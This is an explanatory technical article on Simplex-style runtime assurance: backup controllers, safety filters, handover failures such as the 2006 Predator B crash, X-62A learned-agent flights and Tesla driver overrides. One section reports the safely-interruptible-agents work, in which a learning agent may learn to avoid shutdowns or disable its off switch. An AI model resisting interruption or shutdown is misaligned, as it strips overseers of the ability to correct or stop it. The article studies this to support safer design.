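The last row of the table shows how much the car's safety depends on the backup's performance. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², a car that follows the 13.3 m rule can hit the wall at about 6.7 m/s, even though every program has behaved as its designers proved it would. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, and that the original design may not work for the damaged machine.

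### Switching back and forth

The rule above determines when the backup takes over, but the system also needs a rule for returning command to the primary. Returning it as soon as the primary passes the test again can work badly.

Suppose the car is 13.2 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The backup takes over and brakes. After 0.2 seconds the car is 11.3 m away and moving at 9 m/s. The rule requires only 11.1 m at that speed, so the primary gets command back and accelerates, and 0.2 seconds later the backup has to brake again. Engineers call this switching back and forth chattering, and although every step is safe, it throws the passengers about and wears the brakes.

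One remedy is a minimum dwell time, a period for which the backup must stay in command. With a dwell time of one second, the backup would slow the car to 5 m/s before the primary could return. The primary could then accelerate for only one interval before the backup took over again, so the switching would be slower but would continue. The dwell time must apply only to the backup, because guaranteeing the primary a minimum period in command could delay an urgent switch unless the check covered that whole period.

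Separate thresholds for leaving and returning (hysteresis) are more effective. If the primary regains command only when it could safely keep it for a full second, the car in the example must first slow to 0.5 m/s. This ends the chattering but nearly stops the car. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) combines the two remedies in a model of an autonomous vehicle, where the complex controller regains command only after its commands have been safe for a fixed number of control periods.

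The strictest remedy is latching, in which the backup keeps command until a person resets the system. This suits a machine with a safe state, but a brief false alarm can end a whole journey. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the original Simplex had no logic for returning command to the primary. The paper's design adds such logic.

### Correcting the command instead of replacing the controller

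A safety filter is a less drastic alternative. Every command from the primary passes through the filter, which leaves safe commands alone and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write this as an optimisation problem of finding the command closest to the primary's that satisfies the safety constraints.

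In the example, when the car is 13.2 m from the wall, Simplex replaces an acceleration of 3 m/s² with braking at 5 m/s². A filter that used the same recoverable region would only reduce the acceleration to 2.8 m/s². But that would put the car exactly on the edge of the region, and the filter would then have to brake at the full 5 m/s² until the car stopped. Practical filters often avoid this by slowing the car's approach to the edge.

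Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a filter's optimisation may take too long on a small computer or have no solution, and that filters can chatter as a constraint switches on and off near the boundary. Some filters therefore have a backup. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for a safe command near the original one for a fixed number of steps, and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none. Both that policy and the function that assesses safety are learned, so this backup is not verified in Sha's sense.

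A third approach mixes the two controllers' commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats classical Simplex as the special case in which one controller has a weight of 1 and the other has 0. Intermediate weights avoid sudden transitions, but control is no longer exclusive. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal mixture of their commands sends the vehicle straight into it. Jäger and colleagues mention this kind of cancellation as one reason blended systems are hard to verify.

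### A delivery robot with two backups

A backup with a small recoverable region forces the decision module to switch early, which limits use of the better controller. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the module several backups. The primary stays in command as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the module can also switch to a backup that will finish sooner. An earlier paper, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), examined how to pair a learned path-following controller with a conventional one.

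Jäger and colleagues tested a wheeled parcel-delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Both backups were versions of a standard path-following program. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s. Computing each backup's recoverable region in advance took about 100 minutes. While driving, the robot only had to look up whether its predicted state lay inside a region. This check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

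The researchers made the primary controller faulty by reversing its steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety calculation, the module kept the robot within its limit by looking one control period ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, looking one period ahead allowed errors of up to 3.3 m. The robot stayed within its limit only when the module looked at least ten periods (half a second) ahead.

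The physical robot did even worse, straying between 5 and 11 m from circular paths with a prediction of one period. With ten periods, each backup kept it within the 1 m limit when used alone, but when both were used, the robot exceeded the limit three times, by up to 11 cm. These violations occurred when the module switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Only a prediction of 15 periods kept the robot within the limit in every configuration, with a largest error of 0.68 m.

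The proof assumes a robot whose wheels never slip and whose motors respond instantly. The real robot did not meet these assumptions, so the tests do not contradict the proof. The team found the longer prediction by trial, so the physical robot's safety rests on test results as well as on the proof. Jäger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including slip and motor delays in the advance calculation. The hysteresis setting, by contrast, made no systematic difference in the simulation, probably because the recoverable regions were large.

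The last test used a learned primary controller, a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. With a prediction of 12 periods, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban test track. The backups intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. These results are encouraging, but three runs on one track can't show how the network would behave on unfamiliar routes. The team also didn't repeat the circular tests at 12 periods, a setting between one that had failed and one that had not.

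### When the two sides share perception data

All these calculations assume that the decision module has the obstacle's location. In Tempe, the hard part was recognising that a pedestrian was about to enter the car's path. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the researchers who work with Sha, addresses part of this problem. Its safety layer uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and a simple geometric algorithm. The algorithm provably detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. This height requirement limits the speed at which the car is guaranteed to stop in time. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

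The safety layer has no lane information, so it also stops for harmless objects beside the car's lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets it use the lane boundaries that the learned system has found. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Before overriding the learned system, it can also send that system the positions of the obstacles and let it plan again. The safety layer takes over only if the new plan is also unsafe.

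In the simulated tests, the researchers hid obstacles from the learned system by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each design ten times with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with one in a neighbouring lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
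| Synergistic Simplex, using lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The learned driving model could not accept instructions from the safety layer, so the team tested replanning in another simulator with a different planner. The car avoided an unnecessary stop and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

Safety engineers normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified data, because an error could then disable both the safety layer and the system it checks. Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use a learned function if that function neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition, but an earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because one fault there could mislead both the detector and the safety layer.

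This condition preserves the original guarantee, which applies when only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, neither design offers a guarantee. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error directly causes unsafe driving, *f*₂ the probability that an uncorrected failure to detect an obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error causes the safety layer to err. When both functions have failed, the probability of unsafe driving is *f*₁ with Perception Simplex and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) with the shared data.

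The size of the increase depends on *f*₃, though Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. With invented values of 0.1 for *f*₁, 0.9 for *f*₂ and 0.5 for *f*₃, the probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.51. A high *f*₃ is plausible because a lane error that places an obstacle in the next lane makes the safety layer release the throttle when it should brake.

How often both functions fail together is therefore crucial, and the condition gives little reassurance about this. Two functions can be independent in the software, in that neither uses the other's output, and still fail at the same time. In this system, one neural network finds both the lanes and the obstacles, using the same cameras and lidar. Fog can hide lane markings and obstacles from the cameras and weaken the lidar signal that the safety layer relies on, which would be a common-cause failure of the whole arrangement. A broken lidar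 would affect both sides even if they shared no lane data. In the diagram of data flows, a shared sensor has the same position as a forbidden shared processing stage would.

The study excludes this problem by assuming that all sensors work, all obstacles are stationary and lane detection is correct, and every run took place in clear daylight. The results are good evidence that lane data reduces needless stops, but they provide no evidence about fog. A designer could limit the danger by letting the safety layer use lane data only while a separate check confirms that the sensors are working and visibility is good. Otherwise, the safety layer would return to full braking.

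### What overrides do to a learner

Unlike a conventional controller, one that is still learning may change its behaviour in response to a backup's overrides. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours actions that lead to more reward. If overrides reduce its reward, the agent may learn to avoid them, in good or bad ways.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside, which earns it more reward. It rains on half of the days, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. In principle, an agent could also learn to disable its off switch.

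Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate the value of taking each action in each state. After an action, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows. They differ in that last term:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

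If an override forces a poor action, Sarsa includes that action in its update and lowers the estimated value of the action that led there. Q-learning does not, because its update uses the value of the best next action, even if the override would prevent the agent from taking it.

Orseau and Armstrong give a small example in which each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. An agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total. It can also move to a second state and earn 1 per step, worth 2 in total, but there an interruption may force an action that earns nothing. If interruptions succeed at least half of the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the state without interruptions, while Q-learning still assigns the move a value of 2. A small change to Sarsa's update fixes this by using an action drawn from the agent's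 own policy instead of the forced one.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must sometimes fail during training, although their success rate can approach 100% over time. A Simplex backup does not easily meet this condition because it is supposed to work every time. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust the agent's policy directly, which include many of those now used to train robots.

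Their goal also differs from that of most Simplex designers. They want the robot to ignore the shutdowns when it learns, because rain has nothing to do with how well it carries boxes. A Simplex designer usually wants the learner to change its behaviour after the backup brakes to avoid a wall. An agent that learned as if nothing would ever override it might keep driving at the wall and leave the backup to stop it every time.

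### Training with the backup and running without it

Hamilton and colleagues tested whether agents come to depend on a backup. They trained 880 agents in simulation, using two learning algorithms and several kinds of backup and filter, then tested them with the protection on and off. In the spacecraft tasks, the agent had to approach within 20 m of another craft at less than 0.2 m/s, while the protection enforced a speed limit that fell as the agent came closer. The table shows results for one of the algorithms with a Simplex backup. Some agents lost a little reward whenever the backup intervened.

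| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with backup | Success without backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents became dependent and others did not, sometimes even when they differed only in the random numbers used in training. The penalty generally made dependence less likely. Simplex backups that used a region calculated in advance produced more self-reliant agents than filters did. Hamilton and colleagues suggest this is because such a backup intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more freedom to explore. Agents trained with no backup, but with a penalty for breaking safety limits, were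 consistently among the best. That option is practical only in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

A theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the dependence. It concerns an ideal filter, which blocks every action leading out of the recoverable region and no others. The theorem shows that an agent trained with this filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe agent, provided that the same filter stays in use after training. In tests on a standard set of simulated tasks, the agents broke no safety limits during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

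The proof treats the filter as part of the agent's environment. If the agent chooses to accelerate toward a wall and the filter brakes, the agent receives the same reward as if it had chosen to brake. It therefore has no reason to prefer braking, and an agent that is optimal with the filter may be dangerous without it.

Most of the newest work accepts that agents may come to depend on the safety filter and keeps it on permanently. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns of this dependence but does not regard it as a problem if the filter stays in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. In *FAITH* (October 2026), the reward contains no safety term, and the agent adapts to the filter's interventions just by training with the filter on. *SAFTER* (October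 2026) goes further and includes the filter's correction in the calculation that updates the agent.

Agents can also come to need less correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained an agent to control a drifting car, and the filter corrected it heavily in early episodes and far less later. But a filter that rarely intervenes may still be essential when it does, and only a test with the filter off can show whether it is.

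Such a test should be run in a simulator, and it matters even if nobody plans to remove the backup. An agent trained alone and an agent trained with a backup can perform equally well while the backup works. If a sensor fault or a computer crash disables the backup, the second agent may fail much more often, as in two-dimensional docking, where failures rose from 8% to 66%. Engineers who calculate the risk from the agent's record with the backup on would miss this increase.

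## Aircraft control passed between consoles, pilots and learned agents

A working backup can still fail if it is in the wrong state when it receives control. Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed in the desert near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot moved control from a frozen console to a working one. A lever on the second console was in a position that cut off the engine's fuel. The drone's automation had no learned component, so the accident is evidence about handovers in general rather than about AI.

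The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot, who flew it from a ground station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista. The drone came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency.

### One lever with two functions

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, and only one could command the aircraft at a time. The pilot normally flew from the first while a Border Patrol agent ran the drone's camera from the second. Each console had a condition lever whose function depended on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or the camera.

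| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, so the engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the second console's lever in the middle, so anyone who transferred control to that console without first pushing the lever forward would stop the engine.

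According to NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3:00 a.m. Some time later, a screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the ground station. At some point the pilot also phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp.

The checklist for this situation required the pilot to do the following on the receiving console:

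- switch on the stability augmentation system
- set the ignition to "hot"
- match the stop-and-feather control (the condition lever) to the other console
- match the speed lever
- match the power lever
- confirm that all presets, autopilot hold modes and commands were the same

It also called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. The pilot checked the stability system and the ignition from memory but did not match the levers. He told investigators that he was in a hurry. An avionics technician was in the ground station and should have acted as his co-pilot for the checklist, but did not.

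Control passed to the second console at 3:32:57. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared among several others on a lower display. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had dropped. The upper display, where a pilot would normally see engine readings, did not show them because camera operators don't use them. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. According to the technician, the pilot thought the second console had frozen too. It had not frozen, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure.

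Instead, he and the technician shut down the ground transmitter. This triggered the lost-link procedure, in which the drone climbs and follows a preset route on its own until contact returns. But the drone could not climb without an engine, and it had no program for reopening the fuel valve. A satellite link offered limited control and was needed for the automatic ignition, but the drone had switched it off to save battery power after the engine stopped. When the instructor arrived, he saw that the levers were set wrong, but by then the drone was too low for radio contact.

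In principle, the operators could fall back on a second console, a satellite link and an autonomous procedure. A single lever position defeated all three, so this was a common-cause failure even though no component had broken.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the ground station. The agency had approved him to fly only with an instructor present. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B, and he had not completed the training modules on handovers. Unresolved console faults also contributed. A log recorded 16 lockups since the previous December. Before this flight, when the first console would not connect, the technician had swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. In its letter, the NTSB warns that such a swap may just move a fault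 to the backup.

The letter also says that in July 2004, the engine of a very similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard stopped after its crew switched positions and the fuel was cut off. That crew restarted it. Two such shutdowns in under two years suggest that the design was at fault as well as the pilot, since it relied on a person to remember a lever while dealing with a frozen screen.

### Bumpless transfer

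Bumpless transfer is the standard way for control engineers to prevent movement at the moment control switches between channels. Before the incoming channel receives authority, its settings must match those of the outgoing one.

Software can adjust the incoming controller so that its first command matches the outgoing controller's last one. Many industrial controllers calculate a command by adding a term proportional to the present error and an integral term that accumulates past errors. Suppose the outgoing controller is holding a valve 60% open, while the incoming controller calculates 10% from the present error and its integral term still has an old value of 20%. If the incoming controller took over now, the valve would jump to 30%. Setting the integral term to 60 − 10 = 50% beforehand removes the jump, and the new controller can then move the valve gradually.

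A program cannot adjust a hand lever in this way unless the lever has a motor. Without one, the program can refuse the transfer until the levers match, or it can ignore each lever on the new console until the operator has moved it to the setting already in force. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed blocking transfers between consoles whose levers did not match. The agency and the manufacturer had not released the details by October 2007, so the NTSB could not yet assess the change.

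Blocking the transfer adds an interlock to the fallback, so a faulty lever position sensor might leave the pilot unable to switch away from a failed console. A safer version would compare the new console's levers with the last command the aircraft accepted, rather than with a console that may have failed, and would let the pilot override the block after a specific warning. At Nogales there was time to correct the lever before the transfer, because the drone's autopilot was holding its height, speed and heading, and moving one lever takes a second or two.

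Matching preserves whatever the outgoing channel was doing, which is right when only the display has frozen. But if the outgoing channel is sending bad commands, the incoming channel starts by copying them. In that case it's better for the fallback to start from a known safe condition, even if this causes a bump, which is roughly what happens when a learned agent loses control of the X-62A.

### How an agent gets control of the X-62A

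The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft and try out new control software. It first flew in 1992. Since December 2022, agents trained by reinforcement learning have flown it in tests by the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The first agents came from four developers, including the company Shield AI and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, according to DARPA (2023).

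Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) describes how an agent receives control. The safety pilot, in the rear seat, first flies to the right height and speed. The person in the front seat loads a simulation of the aircraft type to be imitated, which may be an ordinary F-16, and the safety pilot engages it. The person in front then uses a tablet to load an agent and, once it is ready, presses a button to give it control.

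The agent does not move the control surfaces directly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a different program on the same aircraft. That program issued only two commands, a roll rate and a load factor (the number of g the aircraft pulls), and other software converted them into movements of the control surfaces. The experimental system runs alongside the original F-16 flight computer and does not replace it, according to *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) by Calspan, a contractor on the project.

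This arrangement lets engineers change the agents quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that engineers swapped agents in minutes during the first tests, and that its team could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours. An official credited the aircraft's safety trips, the automatic limits that end an experiment, for this speed. Simplex was originally meant to make such changes safe.

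### What takes control away from the agent

The safety trips date from the 1990s and did not change when the agents were added. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental system, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the experience "disconcerting" because the aircraft still seems to be getting into trouble before it slowly recovers. He also said the trips protect the aircraft very well, and that every test so far had been no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

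The full list of limits is not public. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, give examples of what the trips may monitor:

- how far and how fast the control surfaces move
- the angle at which the wings meet the air
- sideslip
- load factor
- airspeed
- roll angle and roll rate
- loads on the structure

An experiment has to stay within narrower limits than the aircraft can handle, so that the safety pilot has room to recover. *VISTA*, a 2001 briefing for researchers by Thurling and Landers, lists load limits of +6.8 g and −2.44 g with the experimental system engaged. The margin has the same purpose as the early switch in a Simplex system, but the Air Force has not published calculations showing that each limit leaves enough room.

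All the example limits concern the aircraft's own condition. An agent could fly smoothly, at a moderate speed and load, straight towards another aircraft without approaching any of these limits. Hobbs and colleagues therefore added separate software to their plan for a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly in formation with a crewed aircraft. The software would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its airspace, with the safety pilot as a further backup. In Have Raider, an earlier formation test on the same aircraft, an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions only recorded when it would have intervened, and avoiding collisions was mainly the safety pilot's job.

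In the dogfights, test rules covered part of this gap. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists criteria for breaking off a fight, including a minimum height of 10,000 feet and separation of at least 1,000 feet. In early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively when trying for a gunshot. They suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the other aircraft, and the engineers added this constraint to its training.

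The safety pilot can shut off the agent and the simulation at any moment, which returns the aircraft to its normal F-16 controls. Only three people were qualified as safety pilots when the tests began. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, a second crew member starts and stops the agent, so the safety pilot only has to watch and be ready to take over. In its self-driving car tests, Uber instead had one operator both watch the road and take notes. The X-62A also has trips that shut the system off automatically, so the pilot does not have to notice every kind of failure.

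### Flights and reported disengagements

Public sources are much clearer about how often the agents flew than about how often they lost control of the aircraft.

| Tests | Flights | Reported disengagements |
|---|---|---|
| First agents, against simulated opponents, December 2022 | 12 | Not given |
| DARPA's dogfighting programme, December 2022 to 2023 | 21 | Pilots never used the safety switch in the dogfights against a crewed F-16; automatic trips not given |
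| Safety filter with a human pilot, September 2024 | 5 | One pilot takeover, at the end of a run |
| Interceptions of a live aircraft, April 2026 | 8 | Not given |

The first two rows overlap because some of the December flights belonged to DARPA's programme. The December count is also uncertain, because AFRL gives 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December, while Breaking Defense reported about 14 flights starting on 9 December.

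The most informative result, in the second row, is from 2023, when agents fought a crewed F-16 and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Kohler (2024) states in an Air Force release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the safety pilots did not have to activate the switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents behaved acceptably at close range. But it covers only the dogfights and only the pilots' switch, so it doesn't show how many times the automatic trips ended an agent's control. And with only 21 flights, even if no agent had needed disengaging in any of them, the true rate could be as high as about one flight in eight, at 95% confidence.

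Newer tests have given the agents harder tasks. In February 2026, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reported on trials of an agent that evades missiles, again with test pilots aboard who could disengage it. In April 2026 an agent used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a real T-38 jet. It completed 27 interceptions in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had mostly given the agents simulated target data. Real sensor data is noisy, and an agent that misjudges the other aircraft's position can make a dangerous approach without triggering a trip based on speed or load.

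A parallel programme that month tested improved safety rules that stop an agent from breaking limits its users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. These rules could cover some of what the older trips do not. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that a human safety pilot is still aboard every test flight.

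### Passing control gradually

Singletary and colleagues tested a way to avoid an abrupt transfer altogether. Their filter, called Guardrails, continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from its present state. The smallest margin to any limit along that path is *h*. The filter then mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*).

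The constant *β* sets how close to a limit the filter starts to act. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. When the margin reaches zero, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control.

As in the blended version of Simplex, opposite commands can cancel out. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a boundary at 30 degrees per second and the backup commands 10 degrees per second the other way. When *λ* is 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 10 degrees per second. The commands cancel at 0.75, and at 0.9 the aircraft rolls away at 6 degrees per second. The guarantee therefore depends on the backup receiving full control while its turn can still keep the aircraft within the limits, not on every mixture being sensible.

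In September 2024 a human pilot, standing in for an untrustworthy agent, tried to break limits on height, position and load factor in 14 test runs over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft inside its permitted airspace every time. The load factor briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the filter limited the commanded load factor and the aircraft overshot the command. When the pilot kept pushing towards the minimum height, the aircraft bobbed up and down as *λ* rose and fell, a gentler form of the chattering that affects Simplex systems. The researchers could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but chose to leave the pilot more control.

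The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft with no wind. The flights also don't show how the filter would handle a learned agent, which might find command combinations that a test pilot would not think of.

### When the computer is the fallback

In the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, the pilot is the primary channel and the computer is the fallback, the reverse of the usual roles. Hitting the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 flying, according to Singletary and colleagues, and hard manoeuvres can make pilots disoriented or unconscious. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It does not wait for permission, because an unconscious pilot cannot hand over control. Hobbs and colleagues quote a design requirement that the recovery must not harm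 the pilot, the aircraft or its components. Singletary and colleagues do not report how many pilots the system has saved or describe when it returns control. A full record would also have to include the times it pulled up unnecessarily.

### What each transfer checks

| Change of control | What the equipment checks | What people have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predator B, first console to second (2006) | Nothing that would stop a transfer with mismatched levers | Levers, ignition, stability system and autopilot settings |
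| X-62A, pilot to agent | Conditions not published | Height, speed and choice of agent |
| X-62A, agent to safety pilot | Whether the aircraft is near one of more than 200 limits; the pilot can also take over at any time | Other aircraft and the rules of the test |
| Guardrails, pilot to backup turn | Whether the predicted turn would stay within the limits | Whether the limits are the right ones |
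| Ground collision avoidance, pilot to computer | Whether the predicted path hits the ground | Nothing |

Most of these checks detect whether the channel in command has become dangerous. At Nogales, it mattered more whether the channel about to take command was ready, and no equipment checked this. The X-62A has less need for such a check because its fallback is not used for anything else. The ordinary flight computer is always there, and the safety pilot is already sitting at a full set of controls. The Predator's second console, by contrast, was controlling a camera until it had to fly the aircraft, and its levers were still set for the camera.

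Public sources on the X-62A give little of the detail needed to judge its handovers. Thurling and Landers list a unit for "engage logic" among the aircraft's equipment but do not explain what it tests before the experimental system can take control. Accounts of the trips describe the aircraft stabilising itself, but not how the ordinary flight controls take over from the agent's last command, or how much height and time a recovery uses. The Air Force could help most by publishing a table that gives, for each automatic trip, the limit involved and the time until stable flight.

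## Driver override in partly automated cars

An override is an input, usually from a person, that displaces some or all of the active channel's commands. A car driver's override often removes only part of the automation, whereas the safety pilot on the X-62A can remove the learned agent completely with one switch. For example, a driver who presses the accelerator may take over the car's speed while the computer keeps steering.

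Most of the cars described here have Level 2 automation, which means the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at any moment. The driver is therefore the fallback channel, as the operator was in Tempe.

### What each control displaces

Automated steering keeps the car in its lane. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car for traffic ahead. Automatic emergency braking is separate and should act only when a collision is close. The table shows how these functions commonly respond to the driver, although models and software versions differ.

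| Driver's action | Automated steering | Cruise control | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | Usually ends | Ends | Stays available and may add force |
| Turns the wheel | Ends or pauses, or continues after a small correction | Often continues | Stays available, but a sharp turn may cancel it |
| Presses the accelerator | Usually continues | Gives way until the driver releases the pedal | Varies; a hard press may cancel it |

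The brake comes closest to a complete override. Steering does not always turn the system off. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, accepts steering from the driver and stays active as long as the car remains in its lane.

The accelerator works as it does in ordinary cruise control, where the driver, who is still steering, can speed up to overtake and the car then returns to its set speed. In a partly automated car, pressing the pedal overrides the braking that cruise control would have done for traffic ahead, but the system keeps steering. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in BlueCruise's hands-free mode, the system switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel.

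Some cars let the driver turn off emergency braking separately. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, it turns on each time the car starts, but the driver can turn it off for the rest of the trip and still use BlueCruise. Many manufacturers also let the driver cancel emergency braking by pressing hard on the accelerator or turning sharply, since the driver may be trying to escape a collision.

### Key Largo: a foot on the accelerator and a computer steering

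On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing a 22-year-old woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

The driver had switched on Autopilot, which combined adaptive cruise control with automated steering. Cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the driver pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Both sides agreed that he never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way and that Autopilot remained engaged at that level.

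After six seconds of such an override, Tesla's system warned the driver on the dashboard that cruise control would not brake. He received this warning about 66 seconds before the crash. According to the order, the car then continued to steer "as designed" while he pressed the accelerator. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual alert and no stated cause, although elsewhere the order lists no alerts after the first. The car was then travelling at 62 mph, about 150 feet from the Tahoe. Hard braking at that point might have stopped it in time, but a driver who took one second to react would have covered about 90 of those feet before braking.

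The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and did not apply emergency braking, although both functions could operate at up to 90 mph. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking.

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the driver was the sole cause. It said he had overridden cruise control for at least the last 20 seconds, with his hands on the wheel, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Tesla said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could neither brake nor steer. It also said that emergency braking in 2019 responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, and that extending it to objects off the road would have caused needless braking.

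These arguments are stronger against the claim about braking than against the claim that Autopilot played no part. If emergency braking could not respond to a car parked off the road, it would have done nothing even with the driver's foot off the pedal. One of the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged that he had never conclusively said it should have activated. The accelerator still mattered, because speeding up from 45 to 62 mph nearly doubles the energy of a crash. But lifting his foot might not have prevented this crash, since the driver knew that the car did not stop at stop signs.

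Tesla's statement that the driver "was driving the car" is true of its speed but misleading about its steering, because automated steering was holding the lane. The system registered his hand on the wheel as supervision while he was looking at the floor. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers with a camera, kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for, and made emergency braking respond to hazards outside the lane. They also had evidence that he had misused Autopilot before. The system had locked him out for inattention 23 times in three months, and he had often restored access by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. Their experts conceded, however, that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

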